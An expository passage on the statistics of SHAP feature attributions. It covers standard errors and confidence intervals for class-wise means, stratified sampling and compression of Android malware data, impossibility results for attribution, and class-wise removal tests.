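Even a suitable mean is only an estimate if it comes from a sample. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) points out that, for a fixed trained model, the SHAP values of independent test individuals are independent draws from one distribution. The ordinary standard error therefore applies to a class-wise average:

$$\text{SE}(I_{jc}) = \frac{s_{jc}}{\sqrt{n_c}}$$

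Here $s_{jc}$ is the standard deviation of $|\phi_{ij}|$ within class $c$. The mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is an approximate 95% confidence interval, so a margin of $\pm E$ requires $n_c = (1.96\,s_{jc}/E)^2$ samples.

Feature C has an attribution of 3.0 in ten of the 100 minority samples, which gives a class-wise average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.9. The standard error is therefore 0.09, and the 95% interval runs from 0.12 to 0.48. Narrowing the margin to ±0.05 would require about 1,245 minority samples, more than twelve times as many as the dataset has.

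For a rare feature whose attribution has a constant size, the relative error of the mean depends mainly on how many samples contain the feature, and adding samples without it barely helps. With ten samples that contain it, the standard error is roughly 30% of the mean. Reducing that to 10% takes about 100.

The formula fails if no sample contains the feature. Every attribution is then zero, so the standard error is also zero and the interval has zero width, as if the mean were known exactly. But a feature present in 3% of a class has a 5% chance of being absent from 100 random samples. A score of zero in 100 samples is therefore compatible with a prevalence of up to about 3%.

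Samples also need to be independent. Oversampling the minority class by copying each sample 15 times makes the formula's standard error almost four times too small. Malware families that consist of lightly modified copies of one app cause a similar problem.

### Confidence intervals for global SHAP scores

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* derives confidence intervals for a harder target, the mean absolute SHAP value of the true relationship between features and outcome. A trained model only approximates that relationship, and its errors shift the average. The ordinary interval is valid only if those errors shrink faster with the amount of data than is generally possible. The paper therefore adds two corrections, one for errors in the estimated SHAP values and one for errors in the model's predictions.

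The mean absolute value needs an adjustment because $|\phi|$ has a sharp corner at zero, and many features are irrelevant to part of a population. The paper replaces $|\phi|$ with the smooth function $|\phi|\tanh(\beta|\phi|)$. With $\beta = 10$, an attribution of 0.5 hardly changes, while one of 0.05 becomes 0.023. This distortion disappears as the sample grows if $\beta$ increases at the right rate. The guarantees are for large samples, so they are of little use for a class of 100.

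Kim and colleagues also report standard errors and p-values, but these are for the coefficients of the linear model fitted to the black box's output, not for the mean SHAP values used to select its features. For an audit of one fixed model, the simple standard error is usually enough.

### Stratified sampling and reweighting

When computing attributions is expensive, analysts often explain only a random sample, which can leave out a small group altogether. The Drebin data of Melis and colleagues contain 67 apps from the GoldDream family among 126,944. The probability that a random sample of 1,000 apps contains none of them is about

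$$\left(1 - \frac{1{,}000}{126{,}944}\right)^{67} \approx 0.59$$

A 95% chance of including at least one takes about 5,550 apps, and even then one app says little about the family's average.

Stratified sampling avoids this by drawing a set number from each group. A budget of 1,000 could cover 50 apps from each of the 15 largest families, 125 other malicious apps and 125 benign ones. Every family then has a usable average. To estimate the mean over the whole dataset, weight each group's average by its true share:

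$$\hat I_j = \sum_g \frac{N_g}{N}\,\hat I_{jg}$$

where $N_g$ is the number of apps in group $g$ and $\hat I_{jg}$ is the average over the apps sampled from it. Each sampled benign app then stands for 971 apps and each GoldDream app for 1.34. Without the weights, benign apps would count for 12.5% of the average instead of 95.6%.

However, the overall mean is less precise, because it now depends mostly on 125 benign apps. If attributions vary about equally in every group, its standard error is about 2.7 times that of a simple random sample of 1,000. This sampling method suits someone who wants to know about rare families, but a simple random sample is better for someone who only needs the overall ranking.

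### Do compressed samples keep rare groups?

Random sampling is inefficient even for large groups, because halving the error takes four times as many samples. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) instead select rows that together resemble the full dataset as closely as possible. They use kernel thinning, which reduces $n$ rows to about $\sqrt{n}$ and takes less than a second to compress 20,000 rows to 128.

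They compared explanations from compressed and random samples of equal size with explanations from the full validation data. On five datasets, compression reduced the average error of SHAP and SAGE values by roughly 20–45%. In a wider set of experiments, explanations from compressed samples were often as accurate as those from random samples two to three times as large. Most of these tests compressed the reference data. For SAGE, the improvement was smaller on average when the compressed rows also served as the samples to explain, which is the relevant case for averaging over samples.

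The results are convincing for overall accuracy, but the method does not protect rare groups. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the error of a global explanation is at most a constant times the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between the full and compressed distributions. With the Gaussian kernel they use, leaving out a group with share $\pi$ adds at most about $1.4\pi$ to this distance. For the ten samples with feature C, that is 0.0014, so the algorithm can drop all of them with almost no effect on the distance. It would also reduce the 10,000 samples to 100, and the minority's proportional share of those is one sample.

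Baniecki and colleagues suggest a stratified version as future work. Until someone tests one, a cautious analyst can compress each class separately. That would leave about 99 majority samples and ten minority samples, and one of the ten should have feature C. With a minority class this small, it is better to explain all 100 minority samples and compress only the majority.

### Errors that averaging doesn't remove

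Averaging reduces errors that differ from sample to sample. If every attribution also has the same bias $b$, the expected squared error of a signed mean over $n$ samples is

$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

With $b = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, the random error is as large as the bias at 100 samples. At 10,000 samples the random error is 0.01 but the bias is still 0.1, so the confidence interval is narrow and centred on the wrong value.

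One cause of shared bias is a small, unrepresentative reference set, which in a linear model shifts a feature's attribution by the same amount in every sample. Using more reference rows reduces this shift, but explaining more samples doesn't. Taking absolute values can also turn random errors into a shared bias, as it did for common words like "the".

An attribution can also be accurate without answering the analyst's question. With a single feature, SHAP gives $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. Even if the model's output rises with the feature near $x$, changing the output only far from $x$ can shift the average enough to give $x$ any attribution, positive, negative or zero. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every method, including SHAP and integrated gradients, whose attributions add up to the difference from the baseline and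 treat features separately when the model does.

It follows that, for models as flexible as neural networks, no rule based on these attributions is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at deciding whether a small increase in a feature raises the output. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well attribution methods answer this question and a similar one, whether the output is sensitive to a feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

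This is strong evidence against using SHAP to predict the effect of small changes, but weaker evidence against using it as a comparison with the reference data. It also concerns one sample at a time, so it doesn't contradict the theorem about extended data, which requires zeros at every point. But averaging many SHAP values still doesn't measure the effect of small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs would detect a relevant sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, if the output cannot change faster than the input.

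*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while attributions to whole groups can succeed. This supports adding up the attributions for the three SmsWatcher component names instead of ranking the names separately.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are correlated, no ranking can at once reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. Two equally good models may rely on different members of a correlated pair, so one ranking can't be right for both. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets and report that class imbalance makes the instability worse.

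They propose averaging the scores over retrained models and reporting a tie where the order remains unclear. If two features' scores differ by $\Delta$ on average and this difference has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across models, they recommend at least $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models, or 11 if $\Delta$ is half of $\sigma$. Explaining more samples with one model can't replace this, because that model's arbitrary reliance on one feature over the other affects every explanation.

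### Removal tests for each class

A removal test has the same weakness as accuracy if the analyst pools all the samples. Suppose a ranking is right for the majority but no better than random for the minority:

| | Majority | Minority | All samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Drop in probability, top-ranked features removed | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.397 |
| Drop in probability, random features removed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

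The pooled drop is almost eight times the drop for random features, so the ranking passes easily. If the ranking were as good for the minority class as for the majority, the pooled drop would rise only to 0.400.

To test each class separately, an analyst can follow these steps:

1. Take the samples of one class and track the model's probability for that class.
2. Remove the highest-ranked features that each sample actually contains, a few at a time, as AOPC-global does with words. Remove strings that always occur together as one unit.
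3. Repeat with random features and with the lowest-ranked ones.
4. Compare the resulting curves within the class, and report the number of samples and a confidence interval for the difference.
5. Do this for the class's own ranking and for the pooled ranking.

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) show in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* that large differences between classes occur in practice. They replaced points in time series in order of importance, once starting with the most important and once with the least. The degradation score is the average gap between the two resulting probability curves, on a scale from −1 to 1. They used 300 samples per class where the data allowed.

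On one two-class dataset, an attribution method had a pooled score of 0.205 when points were replaced with zeros, among the highest in the study. Its class-adjusted score, which subtracts half the gap between the two classes' scores, was −0.001. So one class must have scored about 0.41 and the other about zero.

With equally many samples per class, this adjusted score is the score of the worse class. With imbalanced samples, it is too high. If the majority class scores 1 and a minority class with 1% of the samples scores 0, the pooled score is 0.99 and the adjusted score is 0.49. Reporting the score for each class avoids this problem.

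A low score for one class doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong, though. Baer and colleagues suspect that classifiers associate certain replacement values with certain classes. If the model classifies a flat line of zeros as class 0, replacing points with zeros can't lower the probability of class 0, even if the ranking is good. Similarly, a harmless app with some of its strings removed may still look harmless. It therefore helps to try several replacements, including values from real samples of the other class.

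Data with a known answer can separate the two causes. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer et al., 2025) uses generated time series where the points that distinguish the classes are known. It compares the removal test with a direct check of whether the attributions find those points. If the attributions find them equally well in both classes but removing them changes the model's predictions for only one class, the problem is the test.
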